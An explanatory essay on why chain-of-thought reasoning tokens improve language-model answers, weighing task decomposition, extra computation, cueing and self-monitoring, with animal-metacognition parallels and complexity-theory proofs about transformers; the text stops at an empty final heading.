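# Why reasoning tokens improve a language model's answers: self-monitoring or task decomposition

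## Reasoning tokens, the rival explanations and what each predicts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Reasoning tokens are the words and word pieces the model writes between a question and its final answer. Researchers also call this text a chain of thought. Models answer many questions better when they write it first, especially in mathematics, and developers now train them to write thousands of words of it before answering.

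Why reasoning text helps is an open question. One explanation is that it splits a task into manageable steps and keeps the results where the model can use them. Another is that the model detects that it is unsure or has made a mistake, and writes what it needs to fix the problem. A third is that any additional text gives the network more processing, whatever the words are. A fourth is that the right words make the right knowledge or method more likely to follow. The difference matters to a developer who wants shorter and cheaper answers, because deleting every "Wait, let me check" would be harmless if such phrases have no effect, but would make the answers worse if the model uses them to catch its mistakes.

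### One token at a time

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. The last layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers whether the model is answering "2 + 2" or a competition problem.

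Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula. Let S₀ be the user's question, Sₖ the text after k new tokens, and M one run of the model, which takes a text and returns a token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "add to the end". A pass receives nothing except the text so far, which researchers call the context, so each token the model writes becomes part of the input to every later pass. Working systems do keep some intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in a key-value cache, to save the network from computing them again. But the cache holds nothing that the network could not work out afresh from the tokens, which is one reason why Levy and colleagues regard reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation.

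Writing a token also changes which layers of the network can use a result. A number computed in the upper layers is unavailable to the lower layers, in that pass and in all later ones, unless the model writes it out. The written number enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

In 2022, researchers usually obtained reasoning tokens by asking for them in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each new question. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the worked answer is that he bought six balls, so he now has 5 + 6 = 11. The model imitated this pattern without any change to its parameters. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Models far below 100 billion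 parameters gained nothing, and on single-step problems the effect was tiny or negative.

The example chains of thought that Wei and colleagues print proceed from question to answer without hesitation or correction. They also read 50 of the chains that had led Google's LaMDA 137B to a wrong answer. Of these, 46% were almost right except for an arithmetic error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. Checking might have caught some of these errors, but the examples in the prompt contained no checks for the model to imitate.

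Reasoning models write longer text of a different build. Their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a base model that had learnt to predict text and had received no lessons in how to reason. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags, and took no account of what the reasoning contained. Each response then received a score relative to its group:

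Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i. Training raised the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive score and lowered it for the others. If 4 of the 16 responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25, and each correct response scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore strengthens any habit that the correct responses share.

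Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. At one stage, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reflections. In an example DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", the model stops halfway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the first line. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, also finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a return to earlier content.

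Two details in DeepSeek's account are reasons for caution. Response length and performance both jumped at step 8,200, when the company raised the maximum response length from about 32,000 to about 65,000 tokens. Also, DeepSeek first trained R1, the finished model, on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, so part of its hesitation may be imitation. R1-Zero had no such examples, though its base model's training data presumably included many passages in which people change their minds.

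We cannot tell from the training procedure why the reasoning text helps. Useful sub-steps, extra length, well-chosen words and real self-monitoring would each raise the share of correct answers, so the reward would reinforce all of them.

### Four accounts of one trace

Take an invented problem. A machine fills 12 bottles a minute and runs for 5 hours a day. How many bottles did it fill in February 2024? A reasoning model might write:

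1. 12 × 60 = 720 bottles an hour.
2. 720 × 5 = 3,600 bottles a day.
3. February has 28 days, so 3,600 × 28 = 100,800 bottles.
4. Wait, is that right?
5. 2024 divides by 4, so it was a leap year and February had 29 days.
6. 3,600 × 29 = 104,400 bottles.

Under the decomposition explanation, this is a written calculation. Lines 1 and 2 each contain a product small enough to compute in a few passes. The results, 720 and 3,600, stay in the context, so line 3 can use 3,600 without deriving it again. Recalling the length of February is another sub-task, and its result also goes into the context. The check is a sub-task too, which starts with "Wait, is that right?" and is carried out in line 5. Line 6 then repeats the last multiplication with the corrected number. Wei and colleagues list splitting problems into intermediate steps first among the advantages of their method.

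If the extra-computation explanation is right, the words in the trace hardly matter. The trace is several dozen tokens long, so the network makes several dozen more passes before it has to answer, and those passes do computation that need not appear in the text. The 720 and the recalled fact in line 3 would be by-products, and "Wait, is that right?" would contribute only what any other phrase of that length would. The move from 100,800 to 104,400 is hard to explain with the pure form of this account, because the network would have to have reached 29 days through hidden computation, and line 5 would only have displayed the result.

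According to the cueing explanation, the text works by association, because words in the context change the probability of the words that follow. A rate per minute next to a number of hours makes "× 60" likely, and the product 720 makes "× 5" likely. "February has" makes "28 days" likely, which causes the mistake. Corrections often follow "Wait" in the human writing that models learn from, so when "Wait" is in the context and "2024" is a few lines up, "leap year" becomes more likely. This requires no doubt inside the model, and "Wait" would have the same effect if a person had inserted it.

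The self-monitoring explanation adds little about lines 1 and 2, which decomposition can explain, and mainly concerns line 4. Nothing written before line 4 is glaringly wrong, since the multiplication is correct and February usually has 28 days. According to this explanation, some internal state that formed as the network processed "February 2024" together with "28 days" marked the day count as unreliable. That state made "Wait" likely after line 3 and unlikely after line 1, and it steered line 5 towards the number of days rather than the multiplication, which was equally open to question. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this view and adds that doubt can guide later text only once the model has written it down.

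All four explanations could be true of the same trace. The number 720 may serve as storage and "February" as a cue, and the forward passes spent on both may also do computation that the text doesn't show. Researchers can hope to establish how much of the gain each explanation accounts for, on which tasks and in which models.

### Monitoring and control

The term monitoring comes from the psychology of human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into two levels. The object-level does the task, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level contains a model of the object-level's progress. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. A student who judges that she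 has not yet mastered a word is monitoring, and when she keeps studying it for that reason, she is exercising control.

The self-monitoring explanation requires monitoring and control together, though each can occur without the other. Nelson and Narens sketch one mechanism that acts without any feedback and another, "spylike" one that has information about a system but cannot affect it. A language model could plausibly have either. It might recalculate every result as a fixed routine, which would be control without monitoring, or it might internally mark a result as unreliable without the mark ever influencing the text, which would be monitoring without control.

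The self-monitoring explanation does not require the monitoring to be accurate. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were certain they would recall it, yet they recalled only 49% on the test. Their judgement was poor, but it still determined when they stopped studying. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to be explained, much as someone studying optics examines a telescope for distortions. When a model writes "Wait, is that right?", the phrase should be treated the same way, because it may or may not reflect anything that happened in the network.

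In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) doubt that current models have a meta-level, citing reasoning whose length poorly matches the problem's difficulty, persistent miscalculation and unwarranted changes of strategy. They add a second language model to serve as the meta-level. It plans the work, checks the first model's text for signs of error, inserts advice and stops the reasoning when it runs too long. With a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, while the number of tokens fell by a third. Planning and early stopping account for some unknown part of this modest gain in accuracy. The result indicates that the first model's own monitoring can be improved, but the model may still monitor itself to some extent. Nelson and Narens define the levels by the direction in which information flows, so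 a single network could contain both if some of its internal states carried information about the reliability of others and influenced what it did next.

### What would count as self-monitoring

An expression of doubt counts as self-monitoring if the signal behind it is about the model's own processing, tracks the model's errors beyond what the problem's difficulty predicts, and causes what the model writes next. A signal can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

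The requirement that the signal concern the model's own processing follows work in animal psychology. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) distinguishes private from public grounds for a judgement about oneself. To say whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, a person must search her memory, and nobody else can do it for her. She needs no such search to judge that she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could predict her success about as well. The test is therefore whether an outsider with the same visible information could predict her success equally well. For a language model, the outsider can be a second model that reads the same question and the same text. If the second model predicts the first model's errors as accurately as the first model's own doubts do, those doubts give no evidence of private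 information.

Difficulty needs separate attention because it can produce a convincing imitation of self-knowledge. Imagine 100 problems, 50 hard and 50 easy. A model gets 30 of the hard ones wrong and 5 of the easy ones. It expresses doubt on 80% of hard problems and 20% of easy ones, and within each kind it doubts its right answers exactly as often as its wrong ones. The counts come out like this:

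| | Wrong answers | With doubt | Right answers | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 30 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Easy problems | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| All | 35 | 25 (71%) | 65 | 25 (38%) |

Over the whole set, doubt accompanies 71% of the wrong answers and only 38% of the correct ones, even though the model has no information about its own mistakes. Its doubt depends only on how hard a problem looks. One way to control for this is to have the model solve the same problem many times. Difficulty is then constant, so if doubt is still more common in the wrong attempts, how hard the problem looks can't explain the difference.

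To test causation, an experimenter has to change the internal signal, or a phrase in the trace, and observe whether the text that follows changes with it. Reading the trace is not enough. Levy and colleagues warn that the network might use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something that has nothing to do with reflection.

### The dispute over doubt in animals

Psychologists have argued for decades over a close parallel, whether animals monitor their own uncertainty. In a 1995 experiment described by Hampton, J. D. Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenosed dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. They then added a third paddle that let the dolphin decline the trial and take an easy one instead. The dolphin seldom used it for low tones, but used it more as the tones approached 2,100 hertz and its accuracy fell.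 *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004) brings together similar work on humans, rhesus monkeys and a dolphin. According to the University at Buffalo's summary of the method, animals earned a reward for a correct response, had to wait after a wrong one, and could also give an "uncertain" response. Smith and colleagues read the results as evidence that some animals monitor their own uncertainty.

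The dolphin behaved as if it could tell when it did not know the answer. Hampton lists simpler causes that would produce the same behaviour, and each has a counterpart in language models. First, the dolphin may have responded to the pitch itself. Tones near 2,100 hertz had often gone unrewarded, so it could learn to avoid that range without consulting any inner state. A model could similarly learn to write "Wait" on problems that look hard. Second, animals hesitate before a choice they are unsure of, and could learn to decline whenever they have been slow. Similarly, any reader of a long, meandering trace might respond with "Wait". Third, when declining is offered alongside the other choices, an animal may decline because it is only weakly inclined towards any of the others. The equivalent in a language model would be a moment when no continuation of the calculation has a high probability,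 and an all-purpose word like "Wait" is the most probable next word.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to the metacognitive reading on different grounds. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) argues that Smith and colleagues wrongly assume a response must be controlled by either a stimulus or felt uncertainty, when an animal can also reason about its options without thinking about its own mind. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) describe this reasoning as an appraisal of risk. A monkey that faces a hard choice foresees that either answer will probably bring a dull wait and no food, so it prefers the option that leads straight to the next trial. On their account, uncertainty influences the monkey's choice, but the monkey need not represent that uncertainty.

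Carruthers and Williams cite two findings in support. Capuchin monkeys made no sensible use of the option to decline a trial when there were two possible answers and a guess succeeded half the time. They began to decline hard trials when researchers offered six answers and a guess succeeded less than one time in five. Their earlier failure to decline therefore looks more like a different tolerance for risk than a missing capacity. In a study of adults with and without autism, performance on a task like those given to animals had almost no correlation with accuracy in explicit judgements of confidence, as if the two drew on different abilities. Carruthers and Williams concede that this does not settle the matter, since there might be two independent kinds of metacognition.

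Other evidence favours the original interpretation. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), a review, reports that monkeys carry the escape response over to new tasks, which a cue tied to one set of stimuli would not explain. Disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impairs monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy at the task, and in one experiment the animals used their own reaction times as a cue only when that region was disrupted. Such brain interventions provide stronger evidence than watching animals decline hard trials. Likewise, intervening inside a language model provides stronger evidence than reading its text.

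Part of the disagreement is about the word "metacognition", which Carruthers and Williams reserve for states that represent other mental states. Many animal researchers accept a weaker notion, in which an animal monitors and controls its own processing by simple rules, such as looking for more information when a memory does not come easily. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* (2021) calls this procedural metacognition. Even this weaker notion requires cues that arise within the animal. The three conditions for self-monitoring in language models follow the weaker notion, so they do not require the model to have thoughts about its thoughts.

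### Checking as a learned routine

The main objection to treating self-monitoring and decomposition as rivals is that checking an answer may itself be a step. Schoolchildren learn to substitute a solution back into the equation, and they do it whether or not they feel unsure. A model could learn the same routine through reinforcement learning, because checks raise the share of correct answers. "Wait, is that right?" would then be one more step in the procedure, like "multiply by 60", and the self-monitoring explanation would reduce to the decomposition explanation. Even Kim and colleagues, who stress the value of written doubt, describe it as a linguistic habit that a model learns quickly. Carruthers and Williams's principle that one process can control another without being about it, as attention controls perception, also supports the objection.

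DeepSeek's training scheme strengthens the objection. The reward for R1-Zero did not penalize length below the maximum. A model that rechecked every line would have received the same reward as one that rechecked only the doubtful lines, except where a needless check turned a right answer into a wrong one. Training therefore strongly encouraged checking but did very little to make it selective.

The two explanations still predict different triggers for the check. A routine check comes after a certain step, such as the last multiplication, or a certain kind of content, such as a date, and it comes equally often whether the attempt has gone well or badly. A check that results from self-monitoring comes more often when something has gone wrong in the model's own processing. Dong and colleagues built both kinds of trigger into one system. Their second model inspects the text when words like "wait"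 become unusually frequent, and also at regular intervals if nothing has prompted an inspection for a while. The inspection is much the same in either case.

Suppose the model solves the bottle problem 100 times, and line 3 has 28 days in 60 attempts and 29 days in 40. If "Wait" is a fixed routine, it follows line 3 at the same rate in both groups. A rate of 50% after the wrong number and 10% after the right one would rule out a fixed routine. Cueing would still be possible, since any attentive reader might notice "28 days" so close to "2024", so we would also need the comparison with a second model. The content of the check doesn't help us choose between the two accounts, because line 5 is ordinary leap-year arithmetic on either one.

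The reply keeps the two explanations distinct, but makes the difference one of degree. A model may have learned a routine of checking at certain points, which an internal signal of uncertainty makes more likely. Decomposition would then describe how the check proceeds, and self-monitoring when it occurs.

### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can replace the reasoning text with meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, or corrupt it, for instance by changing 3,600 to 3,900 in one step of a calculation. They can also remove the expressions of doubt and leave the calculations, or add "Wait, is that right?" at random points. Or they can leave the text unchanged and count how often the model expresses doubt about steps that are wrong.

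Blanking is most useful for testing the extra-computation explanation, the only one that predicts the benefit will survive. It cannot separate the other three, because filler removes stored results, cues and doubts together. Corrupting a number tests whether the model relies on what it has written. It is a weaker test of self-monitoring, because the experimenter made the mistake and a model that spots it may only be reading carefully.

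If a model recovers after an experimenter inserts "Wait", the word has an effect, but this result is easy to misread because the cueing explanation predicts it too. Self-monitoring also predicts that placement matters: a doubt the model produces itself, near a real error, should help more than the same words inserted at random. Checking whether doubts track errors is the most direct test of self-monitoring, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from doubt. A model might doubt itself in the right places, but so rarely that its accuracy hardly depends on it. Experiments therefore need to remove the doubts as well as count them.

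In the table, "benefit" means a model's accuracy with reasoning tokens minus its accuracy without them. The entries describe each explanation as if it alone accounted for the benefit.

| Test | Decomposition | Extra computation | Cueing | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens replace the text | Benefit disappears with the stored results | Benefit remains if the length is the same | Benefit disappears with the cues | Benefit disappears, because no doubt can lead to a correction |
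| A step contains a wrong number | The answer follows the wrong number | The answer stays the same | Little change while the topic and the method stay the same | The model often questions the step and repairs it |
| Expressions of doubt removed, calculations kept | Little change | Little change, and none if filler makes up the length | Some loss, wherever doubt words would have prompted a better method or fact | Clear loss, mostly in attempts that had gone wrong |
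| Expressions of doubt added at random places | Little change, unless they start a useful extra step | The same small effect as any text of that length | Improvement, whoever wrote the words | Less improvement than from doubts the model places itself, and some harm to correct steps |
| Does doubt track the model's errors? | No; checks come at set points in the procedure | No | Only as far as the problem or the visible text invites doubt | Yes, even between attempts at the same problem |

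## Proofs that intermediate steps extend what a transformer can compute and learn

Under the decomposition explanation, a written result such as "3,600 bottles a day" helps because later passes can build on it. Theorists study this claim mathematically by asking which problems a transformer can solve in one forward pass, which it can solve if it may write intermediate tokens first, and how many tokens it needs. To prove that a transformer can solve a problem, they usually choose a network's parameters by hand and show that the network writes the right steps and the right answer for every input.

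### Why one pass is shallow

A forward pass performs many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Each layer takes as input only what the layer below has produced, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in a chain where each depends on the one before. A longer question adds more parallel operations but no more sequential steps.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they require, has a close match for this in the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that compute simple functions of bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problem matter here, and in each the circuit's size may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

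- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may read any number of inputs at once.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make it possible to count.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Each time the input doubles in length, the circuit may become deeper by a fixed amount.

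TC⁰ is contained in NC¹. Many of the results below assume that the two classes differ, which complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved.

A single forward pass stays within TC⁰ if the network has a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to represent a position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought still place them inside TC⁰.

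### Composing a long list of permutations

Imagine five cups in a row, A to E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them. An instruction consists of five numbers, which give, for each place in turn, the place its new cup comes from. So "2 3 1 4 5" puts the second cup first, the third cup second and the first cup third. The task is to give the final order. A model that writes the order after every instruction produces this:

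| Instruction | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 5 2 3 4 1 | A C D E B |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | C A E D B |

The model needs only the previous line and one instruction to write a new line, and both are in the context. A single forward pass can write the line however long the list is.

Without the written lines, the model has to process the whole list in a single pass. It can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because the sequence matters: if the first two instructions are swapped, the order after two steps is B D A E C instead of B C D E A. The obvious shortcut is to merge neighbouring instructions in parallel, which halves the list each round. Reducing 1,000 instructions to one takes ten rounds, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers is fixed, so this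 method fails once the list is long enough.

Ruling out a cleverer shortcut relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because a constant-depth circuit can translate every such problem into a list of permutations. If one pass could handle lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, conclude that, if the classes differ, no constant-depth transformer can solve the task in one pass, even if its width grows as a power of the input's length. A constant-depth transformer can solve it if it writes one step per instruction.

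Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate of guessing one number out of five, while shallow models that wrote out the partial results succeeded. A chain of thought also gives the model many labels for each training example instead of one. To check whether this explained the improvement, they trained other models to predict the same partial results at the input positions, without writing them out and reading them back. Those models still did far worse than the ones that used a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers.

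He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many instructions a model can follow in one pass. Each instruction was an element of A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and they trained models to give the running result after every instruction. Two-layer models were right for about the first 8 instructions, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110.

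### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of intermediate tokens, t(n), to the length n of the input:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) contains the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. TIME(t(n)) contains those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and SPACE is defined the same way for memory. So with t(n) intermediate tokens, transformers can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in that many steps, and only problems that it can solve with that much memory. The consequences depend on how fast t(n) grows.

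| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Finding which of two symbols occurs more often |
| About log n | At most the class L, which a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n | No concrete reasoning problem known to benefit |
| About n | Among others, every problem for a machine with a fixed number of internal states | Composing permutations |
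| About n² | Also some problems that require a search | Finding whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, which a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n | Solving linear equations |

The proof for the third row closely resembles the cup example. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can keep track of them. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that writes the machine's current state as a token at each step. On the next pass, attention fetches the next instruction from the input, and the rest of the layer looks up which state follows from that instruction and the last state written. To simulate a full Turing machine, the transformer writes what changed at each step, and attention recovers the latest entry at any place in the machine's memory.

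These constructions use a slightly idealized transformer. Each attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others. Each layer normalizes a chosen part of its input, which is a little more general than standard practice.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer of constant depth that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, even if it stores its numbers with a constant number of bits. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, which are already in the context, so a gate 500 levels deep is no harder to compute than one at the top. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each token's position, and it may use a different network for each input length.

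They also explain why a few steps add so little. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten intermediate tokens, each 0 or 1. Only 1,024 chains are possible, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length therefore stays within TC⁰ in their setting.

### Arithmetic and other problems with sub-problems

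The permutation task is artificial, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, find the same contrast for school mathematics. One task is to evaluate an expression with brackets, and another is to solve a system of linear equations. To evaluate an expression, the model carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest, so (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 becomes 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14. To solve equations, it eliminates one variable at a time.

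If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially with the input's length, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can answer directly. Yet a transformer of constant width can write the full solution, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. The network can therefore produce the whole derivation more easily than the answer alone. Feng and colleagues attribute this to "effective depth", which grows with the length of the written solution because the output is fed back as input. For simplicity, their proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that only finitely many numbers occur.

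The result extends to dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing their answers. A transformer of constant size can write out the answer to every sub-problem if there are not too many and each depends on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier answers. In experiments on four tasks, three-layer models trained on step-by-step solutions reached near-perfect accuracy, while those trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. When 30% of the arithmetic training examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token, accuracy still exceeded 95%.

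None of these constructions estimates the model's own reliability or rechecks an earlier step, yet the written steps extend what the networks can compute from TC⁰ to all of P. Decomposition alone can therefore produce a large benefit from reasoning tokens, so such a benefit is not in itself evidence of self-monitoring. For serial problems, the proofs also count against the view that extra computation alone explains the benefit, because additional forward passes help only if each one uses results from earlier ones. Filler tokens could still help with work that the network can do in parallel.

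### How many steps a problem needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the minimum number of steps needed by an idealized transformer whose attention picks out positions instead of spreading its weight over them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the bounds. The chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for the transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity), multiply two numbers or find a median. The number of steps needed to determine whether a path connects two points in a network without loops must grow with the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. Parity and multiplication lie inside TC⁰, so circuit theory alone would suggest that one pass is enough, but Amiri and colleagues began from evidence that transformers need written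 steps for these problems in practice too.

He and colleagues prove limits that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its contents, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling. This is because the replacement and the final answer together take only a constant number of passes, which amount to a shallow circuit. For A₅ the ceiling is practically 1 in 60, the rate of guessing. That figure must also rest on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since an unconditional proof of it would prove the conjecture. Small models that had learnt to write the running product scored 100% with it and between 1.5% and 1.9% without it.

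Another theorem limits how much a developer can shorten the reasoning text. If a shallow computation could closely imitate a model's reasoning chains, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by at most the imitation error. Therefore, no training method can fit the reasoning for such a task into a number of tokens that stays fixed as inputs get longer.

The theory does not explain some other results in the same paper. Models trained to write only every second running product, or every fourth, and so on, all stayed at the guessing rate. Four layers can track about 30 elements in one pass, so the network should have had ample capacity to combine two at a time, and the obstacle was presumably training.

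They also gave the permutation task, described in words, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With only four rotations to combine, the largest model scored 62% with its full reasoning, and no model scored above 3% without it. The models did just as badly without reasoning on two related tasks that a single pass could in principle solve perfectly, so the depth theorems can't explain why they needed written steps there.

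The same caution applies to everyday questions, because the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while the bottle problem takes a few multiplications and a check of the calendar. A network with dozens of layers may be deep enough to do all of that in one pass and still get the answer wrong. For short problems, what models can learn may better explain why intermediate steps help.

### Learning from sub-tasks

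*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a task that is easy to compute but hard to learn. Given a string of bits, the learner must say whether the relevant half contains an odd or even number of 1s, without being told which bits are relevant. For example, if bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 of the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 are relevant, their values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd".

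A learner that has identified three of the four bits still gets only half the answers right, so its accuracy gives no sign that it is close. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the relevant half. Now suppose that each training example also shows the parity of bits 1 and 4, then of bits 6 and 7, and then of the two results combined. To learn the first of these labels, the model has to find the right pair of bits among only 496. Each later label also depends on just two values, which are either input bits or earlier labels.

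Wies and colleagues prove that the number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the input's length when the sub-task labels are included, and exponentially when they are not. They also prove that every problem in P can be learnt in a polynomial number of updates if the training data contain enough intermediate results. Their proofs concern a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The proof that parity is hard to learn without the labels applies to ordinary full gradient descent, and another training method can learn parities from a specially chosen starting point. But they found the same gap in a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. Without the sub-task labels, it had learnt nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million training steps, while with them it learnt the task easily.

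Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's provides no such labels. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies this case using a task related to finding paths in a graph. No fixed-depth transformer can solve the task in one step if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but a single-layer transformer can solve it by writing intermediate steps. The paper's main claim is that rewarding the answer alone can lead a transformer to write these steps, but only with the right training data.

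### Facts that seldom occur together

Answering "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes only two short steps, so a model's depth is hardly the obstacle. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) look to the training text to explain why writing out the intermediate step helps. Encyclopedia pages about France name its capital but seldom describe the capital's weather, while pages about Paris do. A model has therefore rarely seen "France" close to "oceanic climate". Once it has written "Paris", the context resembles text it has seen many times.

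Suppose that A, B and C are facts that may be true (1) or false (0), that training text often mentions A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and that A carries no further information about C once B is settled. Let P(B=1|A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1|B=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1|B=0) = 0.1. Then

P(C=1|A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that has never seen A with C has no basis for a direct estimate, so it will tend to fall back on how often C is true in general. If that base rate is 0.5, the direct answer is 0.5 and the answer through B is 0.82. The 0.82 is an average over many traces. In nine traces out of ten the model writes B=1 and gives C a probability of 0.9, and in the tenth it writes B=0 and gives C a probability of 0.1.

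Prystawski and colleagues prove that reasoning through intermediate variables brings the estimate closer to the truth when the variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. This helps even if the model has learnt each link imperfectly. For example, if the learnt estimates are halfway between the true values and 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3, going through B gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is closer to the true value of 0.82 than 0.5 is.

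The experimenters generated ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which some variables influence others, and trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples from each. A sample normally contained a small neighbourhood of connected variables, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in training. The experimenters then asked the model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. The model either answered at once or first wrote down other variables and their values. Writing down intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate, whether the experimenters or the model chose them. Writing down the same number of irrelevant variables did not help.

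The benefit depended on the training data. When each sample contained almost all the variables, with only the held-out pairs kept apart, reasoning brought no substantial gain. Reasoning also didn't help when the experimenters drew the neighbourhoods from a different network, because the variables seen together were then mostly unrelated and gave the model no reliable links to chain. For related pairs that did occur together in local samples, direct answers were almost perfect, so reasoning had little to improve. The experimenters chose networks with strong dependencies between the held-out variables, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary text.

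Irrelevant variables did not help, which counts against extra computation as the explanation in this setting. Decomposition and cueing are harder to tell apart here, because "Paris" is both the stored answer to a sub-question and a word that makes the right knowledge more likely to follow. The argument does not involve self-monitoring. The 0.9 in the example measures uncertainty about B, a fact in the world, and the model can act on it by writing B=1 most of the time without judging how well its own processing is going.

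### Errors, checks and backtracking

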